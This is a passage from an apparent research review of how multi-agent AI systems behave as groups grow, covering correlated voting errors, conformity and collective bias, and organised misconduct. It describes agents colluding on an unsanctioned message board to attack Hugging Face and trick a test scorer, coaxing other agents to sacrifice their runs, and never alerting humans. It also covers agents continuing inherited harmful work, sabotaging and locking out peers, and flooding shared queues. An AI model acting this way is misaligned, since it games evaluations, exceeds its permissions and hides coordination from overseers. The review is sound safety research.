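| 2 | 100 | 13% | 54% |
| 3 | 22 | 65% | 29% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% | 15% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the highest value at three levels. He finds that two or three levels are best for typical workloads.

The loss may be smaller than 46 per cent, because some of the search results that agents ignored were probably useless. The protection may also be weaker, because the calculation assumes that agents lower in the tree filter out most errors. It gives a summary of 100 findings the same 2 per cent chance of being wrong as a single finding, although about two of those 100 would be wrong. It also treats one error at the top as complete failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

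In other trees, many agents answer the same question and each manager passes on the majority view. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* that adding levels to such a tree either strengthens a weak correct signal or reduces it to chance. If three independent reports are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is right 51.5 per cent of the time. The advantage over chance grows by half, and it grows again at the next level.

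Misread messages work against this gain. If each manager receives three reports and more than one report in six has its meaning reversed on the way up, accuracy drifts towards 50 per cent as levels are added, even when the agents at the bottom are nearly always right. Shared mistakes lower this limit to one report in twelve if all three reports are right or wrong together in 60 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues checked their theory in simulations that met its assumptions, so it still needs a test with real agents.

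### Errors that need no links

A false belief that a model learned in training can appear in every agent that runs on that model, even if the agents have never exchanged a message. Voting does little to correct such errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether facts, solutions and programs were correct. They estimated the correlation between the judgments behind two votes, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so taking the majority of three samples barely helped.

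Using different models helped more, but openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. If each agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time, Li and Hai's formula implies that a vote among an unlimited number of agents with that correlation would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time, or 18 per cent with a correlation of 0.84.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three different models that were each right about 82 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91 per cent of the time, but it was right only 82.9 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of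 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, though including weaker models probably explains part of the gap.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly extra votes stop adding information. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of c, the average of N votes varies as much as the average of

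N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent votes. With a c of 0.6, ten agents are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 1.7.

Correlated errors make mistakes bunch together, but they don't by themselves make the average number of mistakes grow faster than the group. If every agent has a 5 per cent chance of making a particular error, an average of 50 out of 1,000 agents will make it, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong agents will usually be between 36 and 64. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation rises from 7 to about 170, so usually few agents are wrong, but sometimes most of them are.

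Shared failures limit how low a group's failure rate can go. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose error rates all change when a shared failure occurs. Suppose each worker is normally wrong 10 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of cases something misleads them all and each is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The majority then fails in about 0.1 per cent of normal cases and nearly all of the misleading ones, or 5.1 per cent overall. Adding more such workers would remove the failures in normal cases, but the majority would still fail in the other 5 per cent.

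## Do large groups make different choices from small ones?

Agents also have to make choices that have no single right answer, such as which of two names to give a file. A group can develop a collective bias in such choices, meaning a preference that its members don't show, or show less strongly, when alone. Because there is no single right answer, this bias can't come from some agents knowing it.

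### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies collective bias with the naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each pick one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent remembers only its last five exchanges, and its instructions don't mention the larger group. The group still usually settles on one word, because agents that use the more popular word match their partners more often.

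Large groups would need very many calls to a language model, so the researchers simulated them. With two words and up to five remembered exchanges, an agent has 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would pick each word given each memory, and the simulated agents chose words with those probabilities. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Flint and colleagues also ran groups of live agents for three combinations of model and words, and the results closely matched the simulations.

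They tested 11 pairs of words with four models, using groups of 24 agents that all ran the same model. Interaction strengthened, created or reversed the agents' preferences, depending on the pair. With "American" and "Mexican", agents running Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o slightly favoured "Mexican" in their first choice, and groups settled on it more often than that preference would suggest. With "White" and "African", agents showed no preference in their first choice, but groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents first favoured "straight", but groups more often settled on "gay".

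A model that shows no preference between two words in its first choice may still favour one of them in later choices. Suppose that after a mismatch, an agent that picked Y switches to X 60 per cent of the time, while an agent that picked X switches to Y only 50 per cent of the time. Each mismatch then adds an average of 0.1 users of X, even if both words were equally likely at the start. The single model already has this asymmetry, but a test with only one choice can't detect it.

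The direction of the bias also depended on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

### Why larger groups become predictable

Larger groups settled on the favoured word more consistently. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 60 per cent with three agents to 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000.

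In a small group, a few chance choices early on can decide the outcome before a slight preference has much effect. If ten agents each pick one of two words at random, the share picking a given word typically differs from 50 per cent by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the typical difference is only 1.6 points, so even a weak tendency towards one word can outweigh chance.

The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for "short" and "tall" with Llama 3.1, but for "Black" and "White" with Qwen, chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000. Size could also change which word a group favoured. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, and only groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

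Flint and colleagues explain the certainty of large groups with a mean-field theory, which describes an infinitely large group by the share of agents that have each possible memory. Chance cancels out in such a group, so its present state fully determines its next one. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, it changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term covers agents that lose memory k because they have a new exchange, and the sum covers agents that acquire it.

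The equation allows the whole group to agree on either word. Agreement is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents switch. For most combinations of model and words, agreement was stable either on the favoured word only or on each of the two words. In the second case, a large group still settles on the favoured word if its agents start with empty memories, because the starting point determines which word a large group settles on.

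In the preprint's calculations, agreement on either word was stable for all 11 word pairs with both GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large group running either model could therefore keep using the less favoured word if its members had already adopted it. The outcome is certain only for groups with the same starting point, and groups that start differently could be just as certain to settle on the other word.

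Some large groups never agree. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and large groups kept using both.

### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

Agents in the naming game know only about their own recent exchanges. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that can see everyone's choice in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). This is almost certainly the published version of their *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), since the authors are the same and the group-size limits match those that Öz (2026) reports from the published version in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

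Each agent starts with one of two meaningless labels, such as "k" or "z", with half the group holding each. One agent at a time reads a list of the others' current labels and picks one for itself. It has no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Even so, the probability of picking "k" closely followed the same curve for nine of the ten models:

P = ½[1 + tanh(Fm)]

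Here m is the share of agents that hold "k" minus the share that hold "z", and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. F is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If F is 0, the agent picks at random. If F is 2 and 75 per cent of the group holds "k", the agent picks "k" 88 per cent of the time. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

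A lasting majority can form once F exceeds 1, but unanimity requires a stronger force. When everyone else holds "k", an agent still picks "z" with probability about e^(−2F). A group of N agents will therefore usually have at least one dissenter unless Ne^(−2F) is below about 1, or equivalently, F is above about ½ ln N. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach unanimity quickly, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. Beyond the group size at which the force falls below the strength needed, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

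| Model | Largest group that readily becomes unanimous |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

The limit for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain, and the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. More capable models generally had higher limits. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may well agree in larger groups.

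A group above its limit can still be close to agreement. When F is 2, about 2 per cent of agents dissent at any moment, so a group of ten will usually be unanimous, while a group of 1,000 will have about 20 dissenters. For many practical purposes, a group in which 98 per cent of agents agree has made a choice. This helps reconcile the limits with the naming game, in which larger groups became more predictable. Flint and colleagues counted a group as having agreed once 98 per cent of recent exchanges matched, and their agents didn't have to read a longer list as the group grew.

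### How a majority can sustain a disfavoured opinion

Most real options aren't meaningless labels. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "gun control" and "gun rights". They added a term h for the model's own bias:

P = ½[1 + tanh(F(m + h))]

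P is now the probability that an agent chooses opinion A over opinion B. The researchers showed agents groups with different majorities and estimated F and h from how often the agents chose A.

For example, suppose F is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the group holds B. A large group that starts evenly split will therefore move to A. One that starts with more than about 60 per cent on B will settle at about 96 per cent on B, even though every agent prefers A when the group is evenly split.

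B can last in this way only if F is above 1 and the bias towards A is smaller than

√(1 − 1/F) − (1/F) artanh √(1 − 1/F)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With F at 2, this limit is 0.27. A majority can then sustain B even if agents choose A up to 74 per cent of the time in an evenly split group. With F at 4, the corresponding figure is almost 99 per cent. A strong tendency to follow the majority can therefore outweigh a very strong individual preference.

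In tests with 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs settled on that opinion and others on self-identification. When 90 per cent did, virtually all runs settled on biological sex classification. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on its disfavoured opinion in more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

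De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, which they judge against the opinion the group would reach from an even split. A group that chooses "dogs" but would have chosen "cats" from an even split counts as misaligned, whether or not anyone is worse off.

Agents that join a group temporarily can have a lasting effect on its opinion. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 that favoured the other opinion, and later removed them. The original agents adopted the newcomers' opinion and didn't switch back, even though none of them remembered the newcomers. For some opinions, the number needed was less than 10 per cent of the size of the original group, but with the energy pair, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

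The researchers also varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents for three models and three pairs of opinions. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. The researchers suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions reduces the influence of the model's own preference. These trends would make larger groups at least as easy to trap in a disfavoured opinion. Larger groups should also stay trapped for longer, because the chance that enough agents switch at random to free the group falls steeply with group size.

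In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the majority force usually weakened as groups grew. The newer study used different models and meaningful opinions, and either could explain the difference. Researchers therefore need to measure how group size affects conformity separately for each model and type of choice.

### When agents exchange reasons

Following others can help when some of them know more. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents. The agents either answered competition mathematics questions with two possible answers or said whether they agreed with a political statement. For the mathematics questions, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, so their expertise varied. Over eight rounds, agents sent their contacts their current answer and one reason for it, then reconsidered. The instructions described some contacts as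 friendly and others as unfriendly.

On the mathematics questions, interaction improved the majority's answer on average. With all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. The initial majority already came from a vote among 32 agents, each of which had answered five times, so interaction improved on the result of voting alone. But the later rounds also used more computation, which the comparison did not control for.

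El and colleagues fitted a formula similar to the one for magnets, but with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly contacts. Friendly contacts had more influence, which favoured agreement over a lasting split. On mathematics questions, agents with the right answer also had more influence than agents with the wrong one, perhaps because valid reasons are easier to defend than invalid ones.

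On the political statements, where no answer was correct, majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left. The same kind of exchange that improved the agents' mathematics also tended to move their political opinions to the right. A developer who saw only that agents were becoming more confident and more united couldn't tell whether their answers were improving or their opinions were shifting.

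El and colleagues didn't test whether larger groups improve more. Repeated runs with the same agents, contacts and question often differed in whether the majority held, weakened or switched, so chance still mattered with 32 agents.

Sharing reasons should matter even more when each agent holds a different part of the information. Suppose five agents each have one of the five clues needed to solve a problem. More rounds of voting could make them unanimous without revealing the missing clues, because they see only each other's votes. If they send each other the clues, all five can solve the problem.

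### Certainty and harm per agent

Even when a collective bias becomes certain, harm per agent may not keep rising. The table uses GPT-4o's naming-game results for the words "White" and "African". The favoured word is "African", and β is the scaling exponent for the average number of agents that end up using it, calculated from each row and the one above.

| Agents | Runs that settled on the favoured word | Average number using it | β | Average number using the other word |
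|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 1.8 | | 1.2 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 7.2 | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98 | 1.13 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1.01 | about 0 |

Suppose one word causes a fixed amount of harm for each agent that uses it. If it is the favoured word, harm at first grows slightly faster than the number of agents, but harm per agent can't rise by more than about two thirds from its level with three agents. Once every run ends the same way, total harm grows linearly. If the other word is the harmful one, adding agents eventually eliminates the harm, so large groups could look dangerous or safe in the same experiment depending on which word is harmful.

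The exponent of 1.15 happens to match the typical figure for wages in cities, but here it describes a probability rising towards 100 per cent, so it can't be extrapolated to much larger groups.

Outcomes vary less when groups are larger. If 1,000 agents work in 100 separate groups of ten, about 72 groups will settle on the favoured word and 28 on the other. Anyone who compares the groups will see that they disagree and can ask why. If all 1,000 work in one group, they will settle on the favoured word every time, so repeating the run won't reveal that another choice was possible.

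The same applies to questions with a right answer. Suppose that discussion pulls agents towards the right answer on 70 questions out of 100 and towards the wrong one on the other 30. If small groups follow that pull 60 per cent of the time, they will get an average of 54 questions right. A group large enough to follow it every time will get 70 right, but it will get the same 30 wrong on every attempt. If discussion instead pulled towards the wrong answer on 70 questions, small groups would get an average of 46 right and the large group would get 30.

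### From word games to deployed systems

Agents at work often make arbitrary choices that others then have to follow, such as the format of a shared file or the name of a function. The naming game is a reasonable model of these choices, where agreeing usually matters more than which option the agents pick. A collective bias matters more when the options differ in cost or safety, but the experiments on words and opinions gave agents no way to find out whether the options differed in these ways.

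Groups may also have less influence on real choices than on a choice between the labels "k" and "z". When De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used "yes" and "no" instead, models were so biased toward "yes" that an agent didn't reliably follow even a unanimous group. An agent that reviews code or approves payments often has to choose between words like these, so its own bias could affect its choice more than the majority does.

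Wording can also change the result. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tried five versions of their instructions, and agents followed the majority under all of them. But the strength of the effect varied enough that a disfavoured opinion might last under one version and not another. In the naming game, larger groups were still more predictable when agents could add short explanations, although Flint and colleagues haven't established whether reversals still occur too.

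Deployed agents may respond less to one another than agents whose instructions contain little except a list of opinions. Li and colleagues found that agents' posts on Moltbook did not become more similar after the agents interacted. Most of the experiments on words and opinions also let every agent meet or observe every other and used only one model at a time. A large team divided into separate groups might keep several conventions for a long time, and a mixture of models might have no shared bias to amplify.

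There is some evidence that groups also make different choices from single agents in realistic work. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 business tasks, groups were better than single agents at achieving business goals but less aligned. This comparison doesn't show how the difference changes as a group grows.

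Testing for size effects in realistic work will be harder than in the naming game. Flint and colleagues could simulate thousands of agents because two words and five remembered exchanges allow only 1,365 possible memories. With ten words there would be more than 10 billion, and agents that write to each other freely have far too many to list. Developers would have to run live groups of several sizes, starting from different initial majorities, and repeat each run often enough to see whether the outcome varies.

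## Do organised misconduct and exploitation grow with the group?

In organised misconduct, agents help each other do things their instructions forbid, whereas a collective bias can form even if every agent follows its instructions. A larger group could make misconduct worse because an agent that starts breaking a rule has more possible accomplices, an attacker has more agents to exploit, and each member may take less responsibility for preventing harm. There is real-world evidence that agents become accomplices, but it doesn't show how fast this increases with group size. In experiments, agents took less responsibility in groups than alone, but their responsibility didn't clearly decline further as groups grew. Researchers have hardly measured how the number of victims changes with group size.

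Whether misconduct grows faster than the group may also depend on what counts as misconduct. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour: deviant, which departs from norms or expectations; unlawful, which breaks a regulation or contract; and criminal. Flooding a shared job queue is deviant, for example, and breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it. A larger group could produce much more deviant behaviour per agent without producing more crimes per agent.

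### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, relying heavily on other AI agents to read them.

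OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents exploit software flaws, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack peaked. Most were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had a strong reason to cheat, since an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

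The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack itself, assigning members to separate parts of it. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, but these didn't always work. In one case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

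Some long-running agents recruited agents that had little budget left, urging them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One reluctant agent was told that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others. It appears to have agreed. Several agents ended or broke their own runs in such experiments, sometimes producing information that others could use.

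### What the incident says about size

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. Some of the work clearly needed more than one agent. For example, an agent could observe the scorer only by submitting an answer, which ended its run, so only other agents could use what it learned. This fits the model in which activities that need more collaborators grow faster with group size.

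But the incident doesn't give an exponent, because nobody ran the same test with groups of different sizes. The number on the board grew partly because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

An exponent from such data could be misleading, because cumulative totals rise over time even if no agents join. In the first three hours on the board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Comparing these totals gives a β of about 1.4, which looks superlinear. But the agents posted only 765 messages in the second three hours, about a third fewer than in the first three, although more agents were taking part.

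The fall in numbers is no easier to interpret. Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, and activity dropped sharply. It may have dropped because there were fewer agents, because those that stopped included the attack's main coordinators, or because the attack had not produced the information about the scorer that the agents were seeking.

The participation rate of over 90 per cent also applies to an unusual set of agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that did find it may therefore have been easier to persuade than the rest.

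Other agents' behaviour influenced some of them. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 21 mentioned helping others and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer, so most had a reason of their own to join. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part until one of them confirmed a method that worked, and then the share rose rapidly. At that point, a useful discovery may have mattered more than the number of agents already involved.

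### The chance that someone starts

Organised misconduct also needs an agent to start it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, model this as a rare event with many opportunities. If an agent has a probability p of starting misconduct at each opportunity, the chance that it starts at least once in M independent opportunities is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Adding agents creates more opportunities for misconduct and exploitation, but so does running them for longer. Ten agents working for 100 days have as many opportunities as 1,000 agents working for one day.

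The table shows what this could mean for groups of different sizes, assuming that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting misconduct during a task and that half the group joins if any agent starts it. The last column compares each row with the one above.

| Agents | Chance that it starts | Average number taking part | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.05 | |
| 100 | 10% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 316 | 1.8 |
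| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5,000 | 1.2 |

When agents rarely start misconduct, the average amount of it grows roughly with the square of the group's size, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that starts it and also has more potential accomplices. Once the group is large enough that some agent will almost certainly start, growth becomes linear. In 99 out of 100 tests with ten agents, no misconduct would occur, but it would be almost inevitable in a group of 10,000.

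In the OpenAI tests, agents seem to have been almost certain to start a message board. They were already using one on 26 June. OpenAI erased it on 6 July, and two days later agents independently created two more, the second of which became the main one. However, the creation of these boards may not have been a series of independent chance events, because OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May and could have learned to look for them.

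### Taking over unsafe work

Wu and colleagues also measured how readily agents continue misconduct that another agent has begun. They built 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases. An agent received either a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of another agent's unfinished work that was about to cause the same harm. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue.

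Across the four main model set-ups, agents caused harm in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases when they took over unsafe work. The rates for inherited unsafe work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than those for direct requests. Each agent attempted each scenario once, so the smallest difference, 5 percentage points, is a single scenario and could easily be chance. The gap between normal tasks and inherited unsafe work is much too large to be chance.

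For misconduct to keep spreading, agents that adopt it must also pass it on. In the researchers' model, each affected agent hands its work to an average of d others before it stops or is stopped, and each recipient adopts the unsafe plan with probability q. Misconduct can spread widely if dq is above 1, which requires an average of more than 2.5 recipients per agent if q is 0.4, but just over one if q is 0.95. As with errors, adding agents raises the risk of a large outbreak only if it means each agent hands work to more others or is easier to influence.

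The experiment covered only one handover and didn't produce a chain of misconduct. The inherited record also appeared as the agent's own previous work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger.

However, harmful instructions can spread through many agents. In simulated populations of 30, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that they eventually reached between 60 and 100 per cent of agents, depending on the model and the run. The number of agents reached rose roughly linearly over time, apparently because agents exchanged files at a limited rate. Because these populations were all the same size, the results don't show what would happen in a population of 300.

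### More targets for each attacker

Suppose 1 per cent of agents try to exploit others, and each attacker has time to exploit 20. A group of 1,000 then has 10 attackers and 200 victims, and a group of 10,000 has 100 attackers and 2,000 victims, so the number of victims grows linearly with the group. If one message can reach every agent in the group, the number of attempts grows roughly as N², because a larger group has more attackers and each of them can reach more targets.

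The attack on Hugging Face offers no evidence on whether organised misconduct grows with the group, since it was a single case of hundreds of agents attacking one company. One of the few experiments to vary group size tested an attack designed to discover which agents communicate with each other. *WebWeaver* (2026) reports that the attack's accuracy stayed about the same as groups grew from 5 to 20 agents.

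If an attacker finds the same share of links at every group size, the number it finds grows with the number of links. In a ring, links rise fourfold between 5 and 20 agents, in proportion to the number of agents. If every agent communicates with every other, they rise 19-fold, from 10 to 190. Topology would therefore determine whether this harm grows faster than the number of agents.

Larger groups could also protect their members by giving them more sources to compare. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Adding honest sources would provide more chances to catch a lie, but if there were more dishonest ones, they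 could support each other's false reports. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger because Anthropic didn't vary the number of honest or dishonest sources.

### Weaker individual responsibility

People are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A common explanation for this bystander effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because someone else could act. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that in many experiments the share of people who intervene appears to fall as 1/N or some power of it, where N is the group size. It adds that diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because some bystanders later say they didn't expect anyone else to help.

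Even if each agent is less likely to act in a larger group, the chance that at least one of them acts may not fall. Suppose an agent working alone has a 20 per cent chance of reporting misconduct to a human. The table shows the chance that at least one agent in a group reports it, assuming agents decide independently.

| How each agent's chance changes with N | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
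| Stays at 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Falls as 1/√N | 48% | 99.8% |
| Falls as 1/N | 18% | 18% |
| Falls as 1/N^1.5 | 6% | 0.6% |

A larger group is less likely to report misconduct only if each agent's chance of reporting it falls faster than 1/N, where N is the number of agents. If that chance falls more slowly, a larger group is more likely to report misconduct, despite the bystander effect.

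No agent in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, and an automated search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance of reporting was far lower or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Group size isn't necessarily the reason, since some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Among the Avalon-M1 teams, reports to humans also fell with further training, not with larger teams.

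In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether teams take less care than single agents. They compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

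Programs built by teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two other models. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap there was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models.

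Teams building the sepsis program were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients or to try to fix it, even though the researchers counted a team as having done each of these if any of its nine agents had. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

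The teams differed from the single agent in organisation as well as size. The manager had given each coder one part of the program, so no coder had the job of checking the whole. In the sepsis task, appointing one coder as safety lead worked better than telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, which didn't reliably close the gap. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, but all the teams had nine agents, so the experiment can't show whether responsibility weakens further in larger teams.

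Shen and colleagues found that groups of agents were less aligned than single agents on business tasks. They sampled 90 simulated consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, and the gap didn't depend strongly on size or structure. The main change may therefore come when one agent's job is divided among several, with little further change up to 16. The gap nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task, and the GPT models showed no consistent gap.

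Their records also show that when some agents refused to work on an unethical proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the work, but a group may stop only if every member refuses. If each agent independently refuses 90 per cent of the time, ten agents all refuse only 35 per cent of the time. Copies of one model would probably all refuse more often than this, which would weaken the effect of group size.

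Two other studies found bystander effects in language models, but neither provides much evidence about misconduct in working groups. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents helped a victim less often as their groups grew from two to six members. Those agents were designed to imitate human psychology, so they may simply have reproduced the known human result. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers 22,500 interactions with three recent models on reasoning tasks, but the models did not exchange messages with other agents.

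### Competing for scarce capacity

Agents can also harm each other without planning to, for example by overloading a shared resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to request a resource, which overloaded if more than C agents requested it at once. Each agent's language model predicted the next number of requests from recent counts, and surrounding software turned that prediction into a decision.

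Johnson compared five kinds of group. When capacity was scarce, agents that decided by coin flip overloaded the resource least often, and identical agents that learned from experience did so most often. Groups of different models that didn't learn fell roughly in the middle. Diversity increased overload relative to coin flips, but among agents that learned, different models caused less overload than identical ones. When capacity was ample, different models that learned almost never overloaded the resource.

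Letting 15 agents form groups of like-minded members reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there was room for 6 agents, but increased it by about 9 points when there was room for 10.

The reason is how much demand swings. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a request half the time, and the resource can handle 550 requests at once. If the agents decide independently, demand usually stays within about 16 of 500 and almost never exceeds capacity. If they all act together, demand is either zero or 1,000, and the resource overloads half the time. The variance of demand grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, when they decide independently, and to N² when they act together. Separate groups limit the swings because only some of the agents move at once.

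The effects reversed when capacity was about half the number of agents, whether there were 7, 11 or 15 agents. With a fixed capacity of 10, they would reverse at about 20 agents. If a developer added more agents than that, learning could start to worsen overload instead of preventing it. If capacity grew in proportion to the number of agents, adding agents wouldn't cross the threshold.

But the coin-flipping agents had an unfair advantage. Johnson set their chance of making a request to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither number. Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the overload, winning 84 per cent of rounds when there was room for only one, but this is not evidence that they exploited others. Agents that held back counted as winners whenever the resource overloaded, which happened in 91.5 per cent of those rounds, so an agent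 that never made a request would have won even more often.

The models in this experiment were very small and several years old. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with large commercial models, which often did worse than coin flips. More capable agents increased the rate of failure.

Anthropic found a more extreme form of congestion when agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Even a small group could send that many, since one program making 30 requests a second would take about 22 hours and ten would take a little over two. Anthropic doesn't report how congestion changed with the number of agents, but each agent's request rate may matter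 as much as N.

### Agents with conflicting goals

Conflict can also start by accident. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out of the system.

The outcome depended strongly on the model. In 120 four-hour runs per model, agents using Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of them, although they sometimes locked others out first. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. In the successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and often asked a human to decide.

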